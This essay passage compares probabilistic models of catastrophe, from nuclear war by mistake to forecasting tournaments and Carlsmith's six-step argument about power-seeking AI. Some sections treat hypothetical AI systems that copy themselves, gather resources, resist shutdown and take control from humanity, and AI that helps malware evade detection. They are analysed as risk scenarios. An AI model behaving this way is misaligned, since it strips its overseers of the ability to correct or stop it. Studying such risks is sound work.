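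Again, only some conclusions about the causes of war hold in both cases. Ordinary false alarms are a bigger danger than nuclear terrorism in both. In Danger Calm, they reach the third level about 17 times as often as alarms set off by a terrorist attack, and in Safe Calm almost 4,000 times as often. An hour of crisis is also far more dangerous than an hour of calm in both cases. The inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only 14 hours a year in crisis, yet those hours account for half the risk in Danger Calm and all of it in Safe Calm. The share of the risk that comes from calm periods therefore depends on the case.

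Because the model covers only war by mistake, it does not establish which remedy would most reduce the risk of nuclear war as a whole. Barrett and colleagues warn that a country might exploit an agreement on submarines to launch a surprise attack, and that one side might learn to detect when the other had lowered its alert level. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, describes alert levels as a trade-off between accidental launches and failures of deterrence. Settling that trade-off requires a second model, of deliberate attack, which would also rely on guesses.

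### Other estimates of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, published a simpler model in 2008. He counted three events in fifty years that could have led to a major crisis, one of which did, so he put the rate of major crises at 2% a year. He gave a crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and used the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the low values gives 0.02% a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 0.5%. Baum objects that the rate of initial events and their chance of becoming a major crisis are also uncertain and should have had ranges.

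To compare this risk with others that society accepts, Hellman equated the danger from nuclear deterrence with living among 200 to 5,000 modern nuclear power plants. Such a plant has a catastrophic failure less than once in a million years. Deterrence would still be riskier than a single plant even if his lowest figure were a hundred times too high. He also calls his range a lower bound, since it covers only one way for a war to start. But that holds only if his figures for that one way are not too high, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that deterrence made the probability of nuclear war almost zero.

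In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman puts the total risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year and argues that an estimate accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude is enough. At 1% a year, a child born today has a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years. At one in 100 million a year, the danger is negligible. An estimate that rough can distinguish between those two risks. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% a year, which is two orders of magnitude below Hellman's figure and lowers the child's chance to less than 1%.

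Hellman draws much of his evidence from near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the probability that the crew would have used it. But in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note that by other accounts the submarine never came close to launching. They collected 60 historical incidents and 14 scenarios for the outbreak of war, but declined to calculate a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war and the result would be largely guesswork.

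Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, calculated the probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years. He considered crises, false alarms and conventional wars that turn nuclear, and put the total above 50%, which Baum gives as 61%. For the Cuban missile crisis he used 21.3%, based on the personal estimates of President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy. Baum says that many of the other inputs are Lundgren's own estimates and that none of them has a range. If Lundgren combined the routes to war as independent risks, removing the Cuban crisis would lower the total only to about 50%. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on the inputs that are hardest for readers to check. Because he offers a single probability and no comparison, a reader who rejects those inputs can conclude little from his analysis.

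Lundgren's 61% works out at about 1.4% a year, close to Hellman's 1% and to Barrett and colleagues' Danger Calm median of 0.9%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates rely heavily on the Cuban missile crisis and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. Their estimate also covers only war by mistake, whereas Hellman's covers every cause. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counts only two serious incidents, in 1962 and 1983, and gets an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.3% a year.

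In 1985, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Neu modelled the US systems that warn leaders of an attack and pass on their orders. These systems can fail by prompting a launch when there is no attack, or by failing to report a real one. According to Baum, Paté-Cornell and Neu called their inputs "deliberately arbitrary", yet found that mistaken launches were the dominant risk. Baum thinks this finding may have no meaning in the real world.

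A simplified version of the comparison shows what it depends on. Let *f* be the yearly probability of a mistaken launch, *a* the yearly probability of a real attack, and *m* the chance that the system misses one. Mistaken launches are the more frequent failure when

*f* > *a* × *m*.

Since *m* cannot exceed 1, this is always true if a mistaken launch is more likely than a real attack. Someone who believes that can accept the conclusion without trusting any of the arbitrary inputs. Someone who thinks attacks are more likely has to estimate how often the system would miss an attack. The comparison covers only how often each failure happens, and a government might consider one much worse than the other.

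### What the National Academies recommended

The 2023 National Academies committee was also more confident about comparisons than about overall estimates. It found that risk analysis can clarify assumptions, organise thinking about interacting factors, and identify missing evidence. But it found it unclear how relevant an overall estimate of the risk of nuclear war is to policy, because the uncertainties are so large and decision-makers differ in how much risk they will accept.

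The committee saw more promise in narrower questions, such as whether a command system transmits orders as intended or how often a detector at a border crossing misses radioactive material. Engineers can test those systems. The committee also concluded that differences in risk between options may be more useful to a decision-maker than the absolute risk, and easier to explain.

The National Academies committee acknowledged that an analyst generally has to start from an absolute risk to calculate a relative one. This matters little when comparing two remedies against the same kind of war, because both estimates depend on the same unknown launch probability. Nuclear war and an engineered pandemic share no such factor, so a government dividing its budget between them needs absolute figures, which these models cannot reliably provide.

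Officials have rarely tested such models in practice. The National Academies committee's 2024 follow-up lists the methods that US agencies described to it. For nuclear war, these were mostly intelligence assessments, war games and tabletop exercises, while the Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic analysis for nuclear terrorism. Baum likewise found that risk analysis had played little part in decisions about nuclear weapons, so there are few cases from which to judge whether it improves them.

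### How to average the experts

Models of AI catastrophe raise a further problem, because their inputs usually come from experts who disagree. Alex Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* uses experts' answers to arrive at a probability of 1.6%, but that figure depends on how one averages the answers.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 99% probability of catastrophe and the other with a 1% probability. The arithmetic mean, half the sum, is 50%. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, is √(0.99 × 0.01), or 9.9%. Some analysts instead take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 99% becomes 99 to 1. The table adds a second pair of estimates, both below 50%.

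| Two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 9.9% | 50% |
| 20% and 0.1% | 10% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

If catastrophe has a 99% chance in one world and a 1% chance in another, and the two worlds are equally likely, the arithmetic mean of 50% is correct. Out of 200 such cases, 100 of each kind, about 99 + 1 = 100 would end in catastrophe. The geometric mean is 9.9%, and an insurer who based premiums on it would soon be bankrupt. It is also inconsistent, because it gives "no catastrophe" 9.9% as well, so the two probabilities add up to only about 20%.

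Two experts' estimates can't always be treated as two equally likely worlds, though, because the experts may have made different errors in reading the same evidence. The geometric mean of their odds is then a reasonable way to even out the errors, and it always gives probabilities that add up to one. But one expert who is very confident that nothing will happen can lower it greatly. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Similarly, one very high estimate can greatly raise the arithmetic mean. If nine experts say 0.1% and the tenth says 90%, the arithmetic mean is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.25%.

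The title of Bates's essay recalls *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which replaced fixed inputs with ranges and so changed the chance of an empty galaxy but not the average number of inhabited stars. A model of AI catastrophe differs because its output is already the probability of interest. When the inputs are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, so replacing fixed inputs with ranges that have the same averages does not change the overall probability. A much lower figure must come from summarising the results differently, such as with a median or a geometric mean.

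The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean may also affect estimates of nuclear war. Hellman reports that Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even. Lundgren's 21.3% is the arithmetic mean of 41.7%, the middle of that range, and 1%, so Bundy's estimate was probably about 1%. The geometric mean of those two figures is 6.5%. Using it would lower Lundgren's total from 61% to about 54%, if he combined the routes to war as independent risks.

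Some conclusions hold whichever average is used. With estimates of 20% and 0.1%, a precaution with a break-even probability of 1% is worth buying under all three methods, but one with a break-even probability of 5% is worth buying only under the arithmetic mean. None of the methods resolves the experts' disagreement, and a reader who sees only 1.6% can't tell whether everyone said roughly that or half of them said 20%.

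### Robust or built in?

A conclusion can also survive changes to a model's inputs only because the model's structure guarantees it. In the early 1980s, Bernard Bereanu, a mathematician in Bucharest, modelled false alarms that occur at random while missiles take less and less time to reach their targets. He assumed that a country would launch whenever it couldn't resolve an alarm in time, and concluded that nuclear war would eventually happen "with probability 1". In his model, fewer alarms would delay the war, but no alarm rate above zero would prevent it. Baum replies that missiles have not become much faster and that people have held back from launching during unresolved alarms.

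A first test is to look for input values that would reverse the conclusion. If there are none, the conclusion comes from a structural assumption, which needs its own evidence. For example, Barrett and colleagues found that lowering alert levels half the time in both countries removes about half the risk. They had assumed that a country on lowered alert would never launch because of a false alarm, so the answer had to be about half.

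If some values would reverse the conclusion, the next step is to ask whether any informed person believes them. The ranking of submarines above alert levels is weak by this test. It depends on the assumption that alert levels are lowered "half the time", which Barrett and colleagues chose for simplicity. If both countries lowered their alert levels more than two-thirds of the time in Danger Calm, or more than 90% of the time in Safe Calm, that would be more effective than moving the submarines. Podvig had proposed keeping forces off alert *most* of the time. The ranking held in both cases because their assumptions differed about what leaders believe, not about how the remedy works.

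The ranking of ordinary false alarms above terrorism holds up better. In Safe Calm, the margin is a factor of almost 4,000, mostly because the model assumes that terrorists strike at random times, which gives an attack only about a 1 in 640 chance of falling within a crisis. That assumption is doubtful, because a nuclear attack on a city could cause a crisis. The United States raised its military alert level after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If every nuclear terrorist attack coincided with a crisis, the margin would shrink to about six, but the order would not change. It would reverse only if nearly every such attack also hit the United States or Russia, looked like a missile strike, and convinced the officers on duty. Barrett and colleagues had no data on these three conditions and let the probability of each vary from 0 to 100%.

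Barrett and colleagues found, surprisingly, that cutting the rate of false alarms reduced the risk less than proportionally. Suppose there have been 30 second-level alarms in 35 years and none reached the third level. With the Beta(1, 1) prior, the next one has a 1/32 chance of reaching it, which gives 2.7 third-level alarms a century. If there had been only 15 alarms, the chance would be 1/17 and the rate 2.5 a century. The rates are close because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers dismiss them. A country that installs better sensors keeps the evidence from its 30 past alarms, so halving future alarms would halve the rate of third-level alarms.

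The hardest changes to test are those to the equations. In 1985 a researcher named Marsh, whose work Baum reviews, also estimated how often radar and satellites would give a false alarm at the same time. Marsh took one false alarm a year for each and treated them as independent. For both to occur within the 27-minute flight of a land-based missile, the yearly probability is

1 × 1 × 27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.005%,

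where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. That is once in about 20,000 years. Barrett and colleagues used the same alarm records, but by their account the six second-level alarms between 1977 and 1983 already involved a second sensor that seemed to confirm the first. On that reading, double alarms happen about 17,000 times as often as Marsh calculated. The difference comes from Marsh's assumption that the two sensors fail independently.

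## Whether models show where people disagree

Marsh and Barrett et al. each published their steps, so a reader can trace the gap between their figures for double false alarms to a single assumption. Defenders of modelling hope that models can also help people trace disagreements about an entire catastrophe to specific assumptions.

Forecasters call a disputed claim a crux if people who changed their minds about it would also change their minds about the main question. A model clarifies a crux if people can use it to find the parameter or structural assumption behind most of their disagreement, if both sides accept that this is what divides them, and if settling it would bring their overall estimates much closer together.

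Suppose one person multiplies 80%, 50% and 50% and gets 20%, while another multiplies 80%, 5% and 2.5% and gets 0.1%. They agree on the first step, so they can focus on the other two, where their estimates differ by factors of 10 and 20. Even if they settled the second step, their totals would still differ by a factor of 20.

### Totals without reasons

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, starts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the source of the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction by AI. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, not necessarily extinction, was 12%, while the median among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, was 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

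These totals do not show what the groups disagreed about. Of two people who both say 1%, one may doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to be dangerous, while the other expects it to surpass humans soon but trusts people to control it. They would want different research and might support different policies.

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants hadn't understood each other's arguments. The institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion.

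### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The institute recruited eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned about it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Individual estimates ran from one in a billion to 65%.

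The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

For each possible crux, the project averaged the risk if it happens and the risk if it does not, weighted by the chance of each, as Ord and colleagues did for a flaw in an argument. It did not use a full model of how AI might cause a catastrophe. For example, someone who gives a crux a 35% chance, and puts the risk at 28% if it happens and 15.7% if it does not, has a total estimate of 20%. A question is a poor crux for her if learning the answer would barely change her estimate, or if she is already almost sure of the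 answer.

The table shows some of the median answers, with the concerned group's first in each pair. "Alignment" is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The medians in a row may come from different people, so averaging them doesn't always give a consistent total.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
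| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| Experts come to expect technologies that could cause extinction | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
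| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

Economic growth would not have changed the median estimate of either group, although it is a popular topic in debates about AI. The opinions of alignment researchers mattered a great deal to the concerned participants but did not matter to the median sceptic. The sceptics cared more about what other superforecasters came to think. These results show whom each group trusts, but not what those people would have to learn to change their minds.

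The question about evaluators was one of the few that mattered to both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a pair of participants they treat as typical, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. They did not ask how people would react to several events at once, so it is unknown how much of the gap a combination of answers would close.

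That 5% is partly a result of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Most sceptics therefore had to expect a small change, whatever the question. But if evaluators did find the dangerous abilities, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold, and the concerned group's median would be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times. So the question looks much more important when disagreement is measured as a ratio and the alarming answer is considered.

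By the end, the two groups' median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political response to AI risk, which had grown after the release of GPT-4. In a survey afterwards, each group could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the gap.

Opponents who work together seldom convert each other in other fields either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but some had learned from the studies they ran when each side's intuition held. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so the forecasters had only arguments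 and early signs.

### How much of the gap is about timing

A few questions about the more distant future were more useful for locating the disagreement than most of the questions about 2030. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. If a catastrophe requires such AI, their disagreement must be almost entirely about what happens after people build it.

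The groups also differed on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 32%, and the sceptics at 1%. This gap is smaller than the one for existential catastrophe but still large, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement about existential catastrophe.

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a lasting collapse in well-being, the median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about speed. But the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the longer period from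 that of the wider definition.

The researchers name three other sources of disagreement: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for them, and how well society would respond. They also found that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. But a sceptic who gave the concerned group's reasoning a 10% chance of being right, and accepted a 20% risk if it was, would still have to put the total risk at 2% or more. To get down to 0.12%, she could give the reasoning at most a 0.6% chance. So most of the sceptics must have distrusted the argument almost completely or had more specific objections, such as the slowness of past technological change.

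Researchers can find such differences without asking for probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI that leading optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It concludes that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions and less about values. This result agrees with the institute's findings, and reaching it did not require months of meetings. But an analysis of spoken arguments can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap. Measuring that requires asking how far the total would move if one answer changed.

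### Six steps to a catastrophe

In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps. In outline, people become able to build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation; they have strong reasons to build them; making such systems safe is hard; some deployed systems cause enormous damage by seeking power; humanity loses control to them; and this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070.

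A project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk built an interactive model of this argument in Analytica. Users set the six probabilities and compare their results with those of the AI researchers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review Carlsmith's report. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each step and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

The model shows that some disagreements matter little to the total. The reviewers nearly all thought that a takeover by misaligned AI would be a catastrophe, so arguing about that last step would change little. They differed most visibly on whether the necessary AI would be possible in time, with answers spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%. But raising that probability from 50%, the middle of the range, to 90%, its 90th percentile, multiplies the total by only 1.8. In the simulation, the 90th percentile of the total is at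 least fifteen times the median, so the other steps must account for most of that difference.

A user who looked only for the widest range of percentages would therefore have picked a weak candidate. When probabilities are multiplied, a disagreement between 1% and 10% matters more than one between 50% and 90%, because the first changes the result tenfold and the second less than twofold.

The simulation draws a value for each step independently, so it cannot show whether the same reviewers were pessimistic throughout. If they were, the disagreement might come mainly from a general attitude that affects every answer, and agreeing on one step would then leave most of the gap between the reviewers' overall estimates.

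Some reviewers did not accept the six steps at all, and the model has no total for them. Their objection is structural. Carlsmith's argument lists things that must go wrong before a catastrophe happens. Others, such as the AI researcher Nate Soares, list things that must all go right to prevent one. Suppose someone gives every item on a six-item list a 60% chance. The chance that all six happen is

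0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7%.

The risk is 4.7% if the items are steps towards disaster and 95.3% if they are conditions for survival. A perfectly consistent person would get the same risk from either list, but people who think about one list may never consider the routes on the other. The same dispute arose in the institute's project, where sceptics said that extinction would require many failures, while some concerned participants said that survival would require many successes. Varying the six probabilities in Carlsmith's model would not show which list is more complete.

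At a workshop on the model, participants found other problems with the steps. For example, an early stage in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage does not fit a quiet takeover, in which AI gains power legally or through manipulation. They also wanted to split the step about safety in two, because even if safe AI is difficult to build, developers might not build the dangerous kind. The participants found these useful points of disagreement by discussing a written model, and they did not need its probabilities to do so.

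The model does let users express distrust of the whole argument. They choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's steps versus broader comparisons, such as the record of past predictions of doom. Workshop participants suggested equal weights. If the broader comparisons implied no risk and the model took a simple weighted average, equal weights would reduce Carlsmith's 5% to 2.5%, a much smaller change than the difference between 4.7% and 95.3%.

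Its builders cite a conflict over old oil platforms off California as evidence that models can end such disputes. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. By the builders' account, a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan, which California then wrote into law. But those organisations had to agree only on what to do with the platforms, and people can often do that without agreeing on every probability, as Rowe and Beard pointed out about coordination. The platforms also already existed, so people could study them.

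### Two factors, seven orders of magnitude

The dispute over laboratory-made influenza strains involved a much simpler model, which multiplied the chance of infection by the chance of spread. Two groups got very different results from it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby warned that research on these strains could start a pandemic, and Fouchier replied that the risk was tiny.

A reader can learn something from the structure alone. If two products of two factors differ by 10⁷, at least one of the factors must differ by

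√10⁷ ≈ 3,200.

Small corrections to both factors cannot reconcile the estimates, so at least one side must be badly wrong about how often infections happen, how often they spread, or both. Both sides used the same equation, so they accepted that these two quantities decide the result, which is more agreement than Carlsmith got from his reviewers.

Laboratory infections are also observable. One side might expect an infection once in 1,000 laboratory-years and the other once in 3.2 million. By the Rule of Three, if the higher rate were right, 3,000 laboratory-years would pass without an infection only about 5% of the time. Counting infections could therefore settle this part of the dispute if both sides accepted the records.

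Fouchier's point about rising safety standards meant that the central disagreement was partly about which laboratories are similar enough to include in the reference class. If only ten laboratories met the newer standards, they would take 300 years to accumulate 3,000 laboratory-years of data. Comparing accident rates before and after particular safety measures in a larger group of laboratories could take less time, but it would require assuming that the measures work equally well everywhere.

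Much of the gap might also remain even if the two sides agreed on the infection rate. If their estimates of each of the two factors differed 3,200-fold, settling one would still leave the totals 3,200 times apart. The model shows what the two sides would have to measure, but they can't use it to decide whose records are relevant.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The timeline model published with *AI 2027* estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One version used METR's measurements of the longest tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. It extended the trend until the tasks were long enough to imply superhuman coding. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code.

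The model gave roughly 40% of its probability to a growth curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI becomes able to complete tasks of any length in less than four years, whatever the starting point. The table shows how long it takes to reach tasks of ten working years, the length Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, took as his requirement. A working year is 2,000 hours, and the figures exclude any further acceleration from AI helping with AI research.

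| Length of task AI can complete at the start | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

The actual starting value was 15 minutes. Replacing it with an absurd 15 nanoseconds delays the result by only eight months on the accelerating curve. When a Reddit user made this change in the full simulation, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the model also gave weight to slower curves.

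The main measurement meant to connect the forecast to reality therefore had little influence on one of its main scenarios, while the 10%, which the original model treated as exactly known, had a great deal. titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the past about equally well, so the data couldn't determine which was right, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached tasks of a few months.

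Here both sides largely agreed on what they were arguing about. Lifland listed the likelihood and strength of the acceleration among his most important disagreements with titotal. He argued that AI systems should need fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks than to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems have many more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones.

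Lifland's revised models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027. He said that someone confident that the trend had no built-in acceleration would get a much lower figure, though still above 10% if they accepted the rest of the model. So the assumption about acceleration passes all three tests better than anything in the institute's project, at least for that date. It matters less in the version of the model Lifland preferred, which adds several stages after AI has mastered long tasks, with durations that the forecasters estimated themselves.

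### Did the forecast come from the model?

titotal could find the problem with the curve because the team had published its code, which ran to only about 300 lines. Nobody could have replaced 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds in a hunch that superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. In that respect the case strongly supports Epstein's argument for writing assumptions down.

The criticism also led Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, to pay titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one argument for acceleration, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that the shrinking delay would make recent progress look faster than it was. They also agreed that a graph the team had circulated did not represent typical runs of the model. Lifland had already put a range on the 10% in a revision published around the time of the critique.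 He first said the criticism would not significantly move his median, then added that it plausibly would.

But the published model also made some judgements look like calculations. Its description included a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark, a standard set of AI research tasks. titotal found that the simulation used dates chosen by the forecasters instead of dates from this curve. One forecaster's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80% interval. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their choices and promised to explain this better. A table listed the forecasters' dates, as titotal acknowledged in a correction, but a reader could easily have assumed that they came from the curve.

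The link between the model and the story was even looser. Kokotajlo later recalled that the team took the story's date from a median based on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. The team then developed the story and the model in parallel, and used the finished timeline model mostly to check that 2027 was plausible. Lifland estimated that the timeline model took about 5% as much effort as the story. Many people reviewed the story before publication, but almost none of them read the description of the timeline model, and none raised titotal's objections.

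A critic could therefore refute much of the model without addressing the reasons for the forecast. Readers can easily find the flaws in its equations but learn little about where its authors disagreed with other people. The same problem would arise if a sceptic in the institute's project had first settled on 0.1% and then chosen six probabilities to match.

The model did have some influence on the forecast, however. Kokotajlo said that his median later shifted from 2027 to 2028 partly because of the finished modelling, and that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. If forecasters say in advance which results would change their forecast, readers can tell whether the model matters. The team gave its account afterwards, so it is weaker evidence.

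The group's forecasts moved again in April 2026, partly because it had cut an assumed requirement for automated coding from three years of human work to one. With a steady doubling time of four months, a threefold cut brings the date forward by

log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6 months.

Anyone who thinks the three-year requirement was better can restore it and see how much of the change disappears. They would still need to know why the forecasters came to prefer one year.

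## Whether models guide research and narrow the range

Once a model shows which input two people disagree about, researchers can try to measure it. Defenders of modelling hope that this will help researchers choose what to study, and that their studies will then narrow the range of estimates. Simple arithmetic shows how a model could guide the choice. Nuclear power, asteroids and the climate have been modelled for long enough to check whether the range narrows.

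### Which unknown to measure first

Take a model that multiplies three independent lognormal factors. The 90% intervals of two of them each span a factor of 10, and that of the third spans a factor of 1,000. On the log scale the widths are 1, 1 and 3 powers of ten, which combine to

√(1² + 1² + 3²) = √11 ≈ 3.32 powers of ten.

The product therefore spans a factor of about 2,100. Each factor's share of the variance is its squared width divided by 11, the sum of the squared widths, so the widest factor accounts for 82% and the other two for 9% each.

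Measuring the widest factor exactly would cut the product's range from 2,100 to 26. Measuring one of the others exactly would cut it only to about 1,450, and measuring both would still leave 1,000. Even a rough study of the widest factor can narrow the product's range more than exact measurements of all the others. If the study reduced that factor's range from 1,000 to 100, the product's range would fall to about 280.

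Each input's share of the variance depends on how the modeller divides the problem. If the modeller splits the input with the widest range into three independent, equally uncertain steps, each step spans a factor of 54 and accounts for 27% of the variance. The total range stays the same, but no single input stands out.

They also depend on which inputs are correlated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If the two narrower factors above always rise and fall together, their widths add up to 2 orders of magnitude, and the product spans a factor of about 4,000. Measuring either one then also determines the other,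 which cuts the range to a factor of 1,000. If the factors were independent, the same measurement would remove less than a third of the range.

Modellers can't simply include every such link between parameters. As Jackson and colleagues point out, five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. With little data, modellers would also have to guess the strength of each link.

### When an answer changes a decision

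The study that narrows a range most may be useless to someone whose decision it can't change. The value of information measures how much a study is expected to improve a decision. The safeguard described earlier, which costs 10 and prevents a loss of 10,000, is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.001. If the buyer knows that the probability is either 0.0001 or 0.01, buying the safeguard wastes 9 on average at the lower value and gains 90 at the higher.

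If both values are equally likely, buying has an expected gain of 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 9 = 40.5, so the buyer should buy. A perfect study would let them buy only when the higher value is correct, which raises the expected gain to 0.5 × 90 = 45. The study is therefore worth 4.5. The table repeats the calculation for other odds and adds a more realistic study that is right 80% of the time.

| Chance that the higher value is correct | Best choice without a study | Value of a perfect study | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
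|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Buy | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10% | Buy, but only just | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| 1% | Don't buy | 0.9 | 0 |

The imperfect study has no value in the top and bottom rows because neither result would change the buyer's decision. At even odds, a reassuring result still leaves a 20% chance that the higher value is correct, and buying is justified at any chance above 9%. At 1%, an alarming result raises the chance only to about 4%, which is too low to justify buying.

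The buyer is most uncertain about the probability when the odds are 50%, but a perfect study is worth almost twice as much when they are 10%. Ranking studies by how much uncertainty they remove can therefore give a different order from ranking them by their value to the buyer. The ranking by value also depends on the odds, which are a guess. If another study were worth 2 to the same buyer, it would rank below the imperfect study at odds of 10% but first at 50% or 1%.

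With these two values, even a perfect study is never worth more than about 8.2, whatever the odds, so a study that costs 20 isn't worth buying just to settle this purchase. A model whose inputs are mostly guesses can sometimes rule out a study more safely than it can recommend one.

### Choosing studies of AI risk

Murray and colleagues have proposed using their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to decide what to research, but have not yet done so. They expect that the expert disagreements that most affect the results will at first be about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, because these have no fixed upper limit, unlike probabilities.

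Murray, Papadatos and colleagues on the SaferAI team ran a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI system. The researchers described the system by the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. They assumed the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a system that could solve nearly all the puzzles.

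Settling the experts' disagreement, which the paper calls large, could change the estimated damage by a factor of at most about 1.6, the ratio of 65% to 40%. If the same experts differed tenfold on the number of attacks, research on how often criminals attack would narrow the result much more. The researchers also excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, so it is worth asking experts what they thought they were estimating before paying for a study to settle a disagreement.

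More detailed models make it easier to see where research would help, but Murray and colleagues warn that the detail also has drawbacks. When asked whether a hostile state could break into a network, an expert can draw on everything they know about such break-ins. If the modeller instead asks about each technique separately, the model will leave out some techniques, and the experts may picture different attacks. Their combined answers may then describe an attack that couldn't happen.

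### Checking a model before the event

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues say that this kind of validation is missing for catastrophic AI risks. Nobody can show that a model is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, yet the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. The workshop did not resolve this problem, although participants suggested several partial checks.

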